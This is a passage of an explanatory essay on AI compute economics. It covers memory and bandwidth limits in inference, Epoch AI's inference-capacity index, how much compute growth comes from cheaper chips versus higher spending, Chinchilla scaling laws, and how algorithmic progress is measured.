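Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how long prefill and decoding take for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips. It assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of its two tasks, arithmetic or moving data, which is the roofline model expressed in time. For 100 conversations, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, prefill needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of data movement. Decoding needs about 30 milliseconds of arithmetic and 920 milliseconds of data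 movement.

Providers can exploit this mismatch by having the rack's idle arithmetic units start on the next batch of prompts while the rack decodes the current batch of answers. Epoch AI calculates that data movement then remains the limit until the rack serves about 870 users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users, because part of the prefill work grows with the square of the prompt's length.

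AI agents work with very long contexts, but each request repeats nearly everything in the previous one. A coding agent, for example, reads a file, runs a test, reads the result and continues. The estimate above treats every request as a fresh start, so it overstates how much arithmetic agents need. In *AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark of such work, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that more than 95% of the context was already in the cache, and that long sessions of this kind now dominate the use of AI models.

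*Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) describes AgentX's first dataset, which came from 393 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. If 95% of that input is in the cache, the model has to process only about 7,000 new tokens, but the chips still have to store the cache for all 142,000 and read it again for every token of output. In the 70-billion-parameter example, that cache would fill 23 gigabytes, so a single H100 couldn't hold one such conversation along with the model. Reusing the cache saves most of the arithmetic, so memory is the more likely limit for agents.

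The roofline gives an upper bound, and real systems can fall well below it. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of a similar model, the chips seemed to reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure also reflects the time chips spend sending data to each other, so it doesn't show that memory is that inefficient.

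### Why training is different

Training is much more like prefill than decoding. The text already exists, so the chips can process a huge number of tokens in parallel and do thousands of operations on each parameter they read. The guide *highest performance inference gpu 2026*, from the GPU rental company GMI Cloud, describes training as often limited by arithmetic and decoding as limited by memory.

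Training also needs fast links between chips. Developers split a large run across thousands of chips, with different groups working on different text. After every step, the groups have to combine their updates so that they all continue with the same parameters. An H100 can exchange 450 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its group of eight, but only 50 with chips elsewhere in the data centre. Its memory is 67 times as fast as the slower link.

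Suppose each group of eight H100s trains a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers and processes 64,000 tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. The arithmetic for each step takes 3.4 seconds at peak speed. The changes come to 140 gigabytes, and the group's eight links need at least 0.35 seconds to send them, so arithmetic is the limit.

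Suppose the developer wants to finish sooner and spreads the same text over ten times as many groups. Each group then does a tenth of the arithmetic, in 0.34 seconds, but still has to send all 140 gigabytes. The links now limit the speed as much as the arithmetic does, so twice as many chips, or chips twice as fast, would no longer halve the time. Developers can avoid some of the delay by sending the first changes while the chips calculate the rest.

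Training and inference overlap more than they used to. Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many long attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. The model writes these attempts by decoding, as it does in inference, so this part of training also needs memory and bandwidth.

### Methods that economise on what is scarce

Lower-precision numbers are the most obvious way to save memory. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 500 at 4 bits. In the single-H100 example, cutting the parameters from 8 bits to 4 would free 35 gigabytes, which would raise the number of conversations from 7 to 34 and the output nearly fivefold. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it would have to convert the numbers before using them, but its arithmetic units have plenty of spare capacity for that.

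Shorter numbers reduce accuracy. Developers try to limit the loss by shortening some numbers more than others. Epoch AI, for example, assumes 4 bits for Kimi K2.6's parameters but 8 for its cache. Shortening also has a limit, because a number needs at least one bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that chip makers can keep making chips faster this way.

Part of a mixture-of-experts model is split into many separate blocks, called experts, and the model saves arithmetic by using only a few of them for each token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion parameters per token, it does a twentieth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size, but its chips still have to store all trillion parameters. With a single user, the chips can also save bandwidth by loading only the experts in use. That saving disappears as users are added, because different tokens need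 different experts. Epoch AI estimates that the chips load nearly all the experts at around 100 users.

At that point, the model does a twentieth of the operations on each byte it reads, so it takes about 20 times as many users to keep the arithmetic units busy. The design can still make sense when bandwidth is scarcer than arithmetic, because training and prefill get the full benefit of the savings. The chips also have to send tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* identifies this communication as the main constraint on such models, since any delay leaves chips idle.

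Compressing the cache saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 stores a short summary of each token's keys and values instead of the full set. According to Epoch AI, its cache takes up about 33 kilobytes per token, a fifth of the size in the 70-billion-parameter example, although Kimi has 14 times as many parameters. The part of decoding that uses the cache takes three to four times as much arithmetic, which is worthwhile as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

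Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic capacity. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the large model's parameters, but the arithmetic used to check wrong ones is wasted. Epoch AI estimates that the method triples decoding speed but raises total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill. It doesn't raise output when a provider already has enough users to keep the arithmetic units busy.

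Providers can also move caches out of the chip's own memory. Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested this on eight B300 chips with 512 coding sessions. With only their own high-bandwidth memory, the chips ran out of space and deleted caches that they later needed, so 60% of their prefill work repeated earlier work. Adding a shared store of flash memory raised output per chip 3.7-fold and raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an incentive to choose a favorable test. Even so, the result shows how a shortage of memory can waste a chip's capacity for arithmetic.

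### Epoch AI's index of inference capacity

If memory and links matter this much, FLOP/s is a poor measure of how much AI work the world's chips can do. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies explains that the index estimates how much of a fixed kind of work each chip can do and expresses the result as a number of GB300s. For agentic work, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A million H100s therefore count as about 40,000 GB300s, rather than the 400,000 that a FLOP/s comparison would give.

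Li then combined the index with data on chip sales. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

No single specification improved by nearly as much as the 25-fold advantage. The B300, which uses the same processor as the GB300, has 268 gigabytes of usable memory, a little over three times as much as an H100. But the memory left for caches after loading a model can increase by much more. If a model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, a group of eight H100s with 640 gigabytes in total has 17.5 gigabytes per chip left for caches. A rack of 72 chips with 268 gigabytes each has 261 gigabytes per chip left, or 15 times as much.

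Larger groups of chips also ease the bandwidth limit, because each chip reads a smaller share of the parameters. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight. The two chips are very similar, so the gain comes from better links between chips.

A change in the mix of chips is enough to produce a gap about as large as the one Li found. Epoch AI estimated that GB200s and GB300s made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Suppose all of these did as much agentic work per unit of arithmetic as a GB300, and all other chips did as much as an H100. If computing capacity then grew 2.6-fold and all the new chips were like the GB300, agentic capacity would grow about 4.5-fold. The real mix was more complicated because Google and Amazon also added many of their own chips.

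The index depends heavily on the work it assumes. If the parameters took up 250 gigabytes instead of 500, the H100s would have 49 gigabytes per chip for caches, and the newer chips' advantage in cache space would shrink from 15-fold to about fivefold. Someone who runs small models with short prompts has gained much less than 4.6-fold from the same chips. For agents, though, a direct test gives a similar result. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a twentyfold advantage over the generation that includes the H100. That is much closer to 25 than to 2.5, although the test mainly measures agents per megawatt of electricity and so isn't directly comparable with an index per chip.

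Neither figure accounts for the chips' prices, and a GB300 is considerably more expensive than an H100. Another chip may also be better value than either. Faisal reports that in preview results from AgentX, Amazon's Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300, though the comparison didn't include NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin systems.

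## From cheaper chips to larger training runs and better models

Cheaper chips improve AI models only if developers respond by training with more compute and the extra compute makes the models better. Developers' response to lower prices is hard to measure because their budgets also depend on what they expect to earn. The benefit of extra compute is easier to predict because a language model's errors fall in a fairly regular way as its training compute grows.

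### How much of the growth came from cheaper chips

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year. Across individual chips, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew 1.37-fold a year. At these rates, spending on training must have roughly tripled each year, because 1.37 × 3.0 is about 4.1.

These factors multiply, so their percentages don't add up: 37% and 200% don't make 310%. Doublings do add up. A 4.1-fold increase is about two doublings. Cheaper chips supplied a little under half a doubling, and higher spending supplied the remaining one and a half. Logarithms give the exact share:

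share from price = log(growth in performance per dollar) ÷ log(growth in compute) = log 1.37 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 22%

For models that ranked among the ten largest at their release, training compute grew 5.3-fold a year, which lowers the share to 19%.

Direct estimates of training costs provide a check on price's share of the growth in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Compute per dollar therefore grew 1.43-fold a year, which again gives price a share of 22%. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs grew more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year since 2016. With compute growing 4.1-fold, that would raise price's share to 38%. But excluding the models that Google trained on its own TPU chips, whose costs are harder to estimate, costs grew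 2.9-fold a year, close to the threefold growth that the price trend implies.

Falling prices account for a much larger share of the growth in computing power across the industry as a whole, about 44%. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Epoch AI's spending-weighted measure of performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The confidence interval on the 1.49 figure gives a range of 34% to 55% for the share due to price. The implied growth in spending, 1.7-fold a year, matches the growth in capital spending at the largest cloud companies, which was roughly 70% a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

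| What grew | Compute, per year | Performance per dollar, per year | Spending, per year | Share from price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1× | 1.37× | 3.0× | 22% |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 1.43× | 3.5× | 22% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 1.49× | 1.7× | 44% |

### Why the shares differ

If the slower 1.37-fold trend is also used for chip sales, the share of their growth attributed to price falls from 44% to 34%. The choice of price series therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap between 22% and 44%.

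The rest of the gap exists because one developer's training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips if the developer takes a larger share of the chips or uses them for longer. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that training runs became about 1.4 times as long each year. Both changes increase the developer's spending, but neither requires the industry to make more chips.

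The leading AI companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for very long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, they have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. If spending grows more slowly than that, cheaper chips will account for a larger share of compute growth, even if chips improve no faster than before.

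People also confuse the contribution of cheaper chips with that of better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6-fold. Better chips account for half of that growth. But the hardware cost of these systems grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, which accounts for 30% of the growth. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* attributes 40% to 48% of the growth in training compute to the number of chips and the rest to faster chips and longer runs, so its breakdown also doesn't separate the effect of lower prices from that of higher spending.

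### When a lower price raises total spending

These shares are not causal, because they leave out any effect of cheaper chips on the budget itself. Economists describe how strongly buyers respond to a price with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity, ε, is constant, then:

quantity bought = constant × price<sup>−ε</sup>

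total spending = price × quantity = constant × price<sup>1−ε</sup>

When ε, the price elasticity of demand for compute, is above one, a lower price raises total spending because purchases grow proportionally more than the price falls. When it is below one, buyers get more compute and spend less.

People in the AI industry often call the first case the Jevons effect or Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same condition applies to coal. If an engine needs half the coal for each job, coal use rises only if the number of jobs more than doubles.

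The elasticity, ε, also converts the accounting shares into causal ones. If performance per dollar rises 1.37-fold, the price of a unit of compute falls by the same factor and purchases of compute rise 1.37<sup>ε</sup>-fold. The logarithm of that rise is ε times the contribution in the accounting, so the causal share is ε times 22%.

| Elasticity | Purchases if the price halves | Spending if the price halves | Share of training compute growth caused by cheaper chips |
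|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | falls 29% | 11% |
| 1 | 2× | unchanged | 22% |
| 2 | 4× | doubles | 45% |
| 4.5 | 23× | 11× | 100% |

The accounting gives the right causal answer only if the elasticity is one. Falling prices could explain all of the growth only if the elasticity were about 4.5, meaning that a 10% price cut would lead developers to use 60% more compute. That seems far too high, although nobody has a good estimate of the true figure. The table also leaves out the fact that heavy buying tends to raise the price.

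In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) derive the response to cheaper chips from a model of a monopolist that trains a language model and sells its output. The firm chooses how many parameters to give the language model, how much text to train it on and how many tokens to sell. A better language model attracts more customers, but more parameters make training and inference more expensive.

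If the amount customers will pay rises with the logarithm of the model's quality, the most profitable numbers of parameters and training tokens each grow at most in proportion to compute per dollar. Training compute is proportional to the product of these two numbers, so when compute per dollar doubles, the firm wants up to four times as much training compute and spends up to twice as much on it. Its demand for training compute therefore has an elasticity of up to two with respect to compute per dollar.

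The result reverses if the firm has run out of training text. Hao and Merrill assume that without more text, a larger model is no better, so the firm trains the same model as before and its spending falls in proportion to the price. This is an extreme case, since real models improve somewhat when only their size grows, but it shows that the Jevons effect depends on the firm having a use for the additional compute.

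Hao and Merrill also calculate that the most profitable level of training spending could have grown at most 4.11-fold a year, given recent progress in chips and algorithms. They compare this with fivefold growth in training compute and conclude that developers have been increasing their spending too fast. But their limit applies to spending in dollars, and the fivefold figure is for compute in FLOP. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, which is within the limit. Their conclusion would hold if chips stopped improving, since the limit would then fall to threefold a year.

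### Cheaper compute or higher expected returns

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) described falling compute costs and rising total spending as a classic Jevons paradox. The two trends are compatible with a Jevons paradox but don't establish one, because spending would also have risen if compute prices had stayed the same and companies had come to expect more revenue from AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given both explanations. Hao and Merrill quote a 2025 post in which he wrote that lower prices lead to much more use, and that the value of greater intelligence rises so steeply that investment has no reason to stop growing. He was raising money for that investment at the time, so the post is better evidence of what OpenAI told investors than of whether either explanation is correct.

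The size of the increase in training compute suggests that expected returns mattered more than cheaper chips. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) compares the frontier models of its time with Word2vec, a Google language program from 2013 that used about a billionth as much training compute. Hardware price-performance, improving at 37% a year, rose only about 30-fold over those 11 years. Word2vec was small even for 2013, so the comparison exaggerates the trend. But the report also attributes the increase mainly to laboratories becoming more willing to commit data centres and engineers to large training runs.

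The chip industry's sales of computing power kept growing in 2026 even though Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May. This suggests that developers had not been buying more compute only because it was getting cheaper. Epoch AI saw signs that sales growth was slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

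AI labs' spending on compute grew even faster. Anthropic's has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Higher prices explain only a small part of this growth. Even if both companies paid 30% more per hour of compute than a year earlier, Anthropic would still have bought about three times as many hours and OpenAI 2.3 times as many.

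Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

When the price and quantity of something both rise, buyers must want more of it at any given price. Falling prices therefore can't be the main reason for the growth in 2026. This inference is imperfect because the 30% price increase is for the same chip, and a developer that moved to newer chips may still have got more computing per dollar. Some chips delivered in 2026 were also ordered earlier, at earlier prices. Developers might have bought even more if prices had not gone up.

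Revenue is the most obvious reason for the stronger demand. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months.

Investors also paid for compute before the revenue arrived. Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the project. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. They were lending against expected income while rents for AI chips were already rising.

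Cheaper chips were still necessary for larger training runs. If price-performance has improved by 33% to 37% a year since 2010, a training run that costs $1 billion in 2026 would have cost roughly $100 billion to $150 billion at 2010 prices, and no company would have paid for it.

Laboratory budgets also pay for much more than large training runs. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. Laboratories need part of their research compute for experiments too, so a fourfold increase in the budget doesn't have to mean a fourfold increase in the largest run.

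### From compute to lower loss

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how poorly it does this, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. They used it to design a model called Chinchilla, and the formula now goes by that name:

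*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain if an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, because nobody can predict every word that another person will write. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model gets larger, and the other as it trains on more text. In the original fit, *E* is 1.69, *A* is 406, *B* is 411, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28.

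Training takes about 6*ND* operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who increases *N* by 1% therefore has to reduce *D* by 1%. This lowers the parameter term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent. At the best combination the two changes cancel out:

α × *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

The ratio between the two terms is therefore the same for every budget, so both must shrink at the same rate as compute, *C*, increases. That happens when *N* grows as *C*<sup>β/(α+β)</sup> and *D* grows as *C*<sup>α/(α+β)</sup>. Putting either into its term gives:

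reducible loss ∝ *C*<sup>−αβ/(α+β)</sup>

With the original values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.15. Doubling compute therefore reduces the reducible loss by about 10%, since 2<sup>−0.15</sup> is about 0.90.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the formula, its parameter term is 0.084 and its data term is 0.163, which add up to a reducible loss of 0.247 and bring the total loss to 1.94. Doubling the compute would lower the reducible loss to 0.222 and the total to 1.91. The total would fall by only 1.3% because most of it is loss that no amount of compute can remove.

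If a developer keeps the same budget and chips improve 1.37-fold in a year, the reducible loss falls by a little under 5%. If compute grows 4.1-fold in a year, the reducible loss falls by about 20%. Halving it requires about 91 times as much compute, which would take 14 years with cheaper chips alone and just over three years at the actual rate of compute growth. Better algorithms shorten both periods.

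A shortage of text can also limit the gains from more compute. If Chinchilla's developers had kept to 1.4 trillion tokens and made the model infinitely large, the parameter term would have disappeared but the data term would have stayed at 0.163, reducing the reducible loss by only a third. Hao and Merrill calculate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76 between parameters and text, so neither replaces the other easily.

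### Later fits give different exponents

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the original data in 2024 and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their corrected values of α and β imply a larger benefit from compute. The values that Merrill and colleagues published in 2026 for three families of language models, which Hao and Merrill also list, imply a smaller benefit. The last three columns of the table follow from the derivation above.

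| Fit | α | β | Exponent for compute | Fall in reducible loss when compute doubles | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 10% | 91× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 12% | 47× |
| Merrill and colleagues, 2026, family 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 8% | 430× |
| Merrill and colleagues, 2026, family 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 7% | 480× |
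| Merrill and colleagues, 2026, family 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 7% | 960× |

The benefit of one doubling ranges from 7% to 12% depending on the fit, and the difference compounds. If cheaper chips were the only source of growth, halving the reducible loss would take about 12 years under the 2024 fit and about 22 years under the least favourable 2026 fit. A forecast over many doublings is therefore much less certain than it looks from the formula. The gap doesn't show that scaling has become less effective over time, because the fits come from different models and different text.

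### Why a small drop in loss can matter

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Almost any model can finish a common phrase, while a few tokens, such as the result of a calculation, determine whether an answer is right. Doubling Chinchilla's training compute lowers its average loss by about 0.025. If the whole improvement came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would drop by about 2.5, and the model would be about 12 times as likely to predict them correctly. Real improvements are more spread out, but a small drop in average loss can still include large gains on the tokens that matter.

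Small improvements also make a bigger difference on long tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task. Halving its mistake rate raises that chance to 61% and doubles the length of task it finishes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. However, mistakes may not fall in proportion to reducible loss, and an agent that notices its mistakes can recover from some of them.

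Test scores don't rise evenly with ability either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a single number for capability and each test a number for difficulty, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(capability − difficulty)</sup>)

The slope *s* depends on the test. With a slope of 4, a model half a point below the difficulty of the test scores 12%, one at that level scores 50%, and one half a point above it scores 88%. A further half point raises the score only to 98%. The same improvement can therefore raise the score a lot on one test and very little on another that is much too easy or too hard for the model.

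Ho and colleagues then compared models' capability with how long people take to do the tasks the models can do. On their scale, each additional 0.1 points of capability corresponds to tasks that take people about 45% longer. GPT-5 scores 1.05 points higher than the original GPT-4, which corresponds to tasks about 48 times as long. The relationship fits well, but it comes from a limited set of models and doesn't measure the effect of compute alone, since the models also differ in their algorithms and data.

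### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The Chinchilla formula covers only pre-training. Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning before each answer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method as Ho and colleagues on a different scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This is strong evidence that combining reinforcement learning with longer answers works, but it doesn't show how much each contributes, because reasoning models use both. Developers have also put most of their effort into reasoning models, which probably widened the gap.

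*GATE* includes a simple formula for trading inference against training:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)<sup>1/*m*</sup>

The model's estimate for *m* is between 1 and 2. If *m* is 2, using 100 times as much compute per answer has the same effect as training with ten times as much compute. If *m* is 1, using ten times as much compute per answer is enough. These values come from a 2023 review that predates the first reasoning models, so they may not describe current systems well.

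Whether a larger training run or longer answers are the cheaper way to improve a model depends on how much people use it. Suppose a developer can get the same improvement by raising training costs from $100 million to $1 billion, or by having the model write longer answers, which raises the cost of each answer from 1 cent to $1. Longer answers are cheaper up to about 900 million questions, and the larger training run is cheaper beyond that. The developer can also use longer answers only for difficult questions and answer the rest for 1 cent each.

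Falling hardware prices have favoured larger pre-training runs, because inference and reinforcement learning depend more on memory and bandwidth, which have become cheaper more slowly than arithmetic. If all computing became cheaper at the same rate, the choice between these options would stay the same. According to *GATE*, most individual methods for trading training compute against inference compute can reduce one by at most a factor of 10 to 100 by increasing the other, and combining methods rarely extends this range by much. Beyond that range, more inference cannot make up for a model that is too weak for the problem.

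## How much AI progress comes from hardware and how much from algorithms

To separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute, researchers choose a fixed level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it falls as methods improve. The factor by which it falls is called the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers measure compute in operations rather than dollars, so chip prices don't directly affect the comparison.

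### The first measurements

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records of progress in solving logic problems, playing chess and Go, factoring large numbers, simulating physics, planning operations and machine learning. It found that better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades, and roughly half of that gain came from faster hardware.

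Grace warned that records of algorithmic progress probably exaggerate it, because people like to write about problems on which progress has been fast. Programs for logic problems improved by only 5% to 15% a year in regular competitions, but much faster in surveys whose problems were chosen afterwards.

Pairing old software with new hardware, and new software with old hardware, gives a more direct test, as AI Impacts suggested in 2015. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who ran 2019 programs for logic problems on computers from around 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

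*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applies the fixed-performance method to image recognition. It counts the operations needed to train a series of well-known programs to the accuracy of AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019, EfficientNet needed only a forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. The two gains multiply, so together they would have cut the cost nearly 500-fold.

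The 44-fold gain depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been only 30-fold. The gain also depends on the task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in just three years.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can depend even more on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, it halved every 20 days, which would be a 250,000-fold improvement in a year. Very few programs could reach 88%, so this rate probably reflects a handful of releases close together.

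The method also can't measure the progress that makes a task possible in the first place. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, because nobody had enough compute to try. Hernandez and Brown therefore think the 44-fold figure probably underestimates algorithmic progress.

### A statistical model for language

Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. The models had many different losses, so the researchers couldn't simply compare compute at one fixed level. They added algorithmic progress to the Chinchilla formula instead:

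*L* = *A*/(*q*<sub>N</sub>*N*)<sup>α</sup> + *B*/(*q*<sub>D</sub>*D*)<sup>β</sup>

As before, *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The new factors, *q*<sub>N</sub> and *q*<sub>D</sub>, measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its training text, and each grows by a constant percentage a year. If both grow 70%, a model performs like one that previously needed 70% more parameters and 70% more text. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the improvement is equivalent to 2.9 times as much compute. The main version of the formula omits irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

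The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated this rate to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, though later papers often date the same gain from 2012. Training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew 22-billion-fold. However, the data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain from algorithms, so the total depends on their formula holding over the whole period.

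Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in the models' predictions among its causes. This method adds the causes in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Larger models and more text accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5% to 40%. Algorithms contributed about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% from an early Transformer to GPT-3. (The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design that nearly all language models now use.) The share fell because developers had begun to increase compute much faster, though algorithmic progress didn't clearly slow down in those years.

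### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

Suppose that every year developers use four times as much compute, their methods improve, and the loss falls by 20%. A regression that predicts the loss from compute and date can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods, because both increased steadily. Researchers can separate them only by using models trained with unusually much or little compute for their date, and those models may be unusual in other ways.

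Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that estimates of algorithmic progress are probably biased, because laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. The formula behind these estimates also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. This is clearly false, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' own technology can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61.

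This error could make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If laboratories with better algorithms also train on more text, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the text and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let a laboratory win with a smaller training run, the regression overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with true progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the amount of training text and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

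Whitfill also gives a reason to suspect that the 2024 estimate is too high. The exponent for training text, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed but about 0.04 in the regression. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Dividing the growth rate (not the total gain) by nine would shrink the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. That is too low to believe, because the switch to Transformers alone gives a larger gain in direct experiments, even with tiny models.

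Much of the gap between the two exponents probably has a simpler cause, which is that the experiments subtract irreducible loss before measuring how quickly the rest falls, and the regression doesn't. In the original Chinchilla formula, doubling Chinchilla's training text shrinks the data term by 18% but the total loss by only 1.5%, so a formula fitted to total loss needs a much smaller exponent. Ho and colleagues also report that including irreducible loss hardly changes their halving time. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass. The general objection is stronger than that figure, because it applies to almost any estimate based on models that laboratories chose to build.

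### Comparing models with the same recipe

One remedy is to look at models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Ho and colleagues did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which came out in December 2025. They took the capability scores they had calculated from 38 tests and assumed that:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

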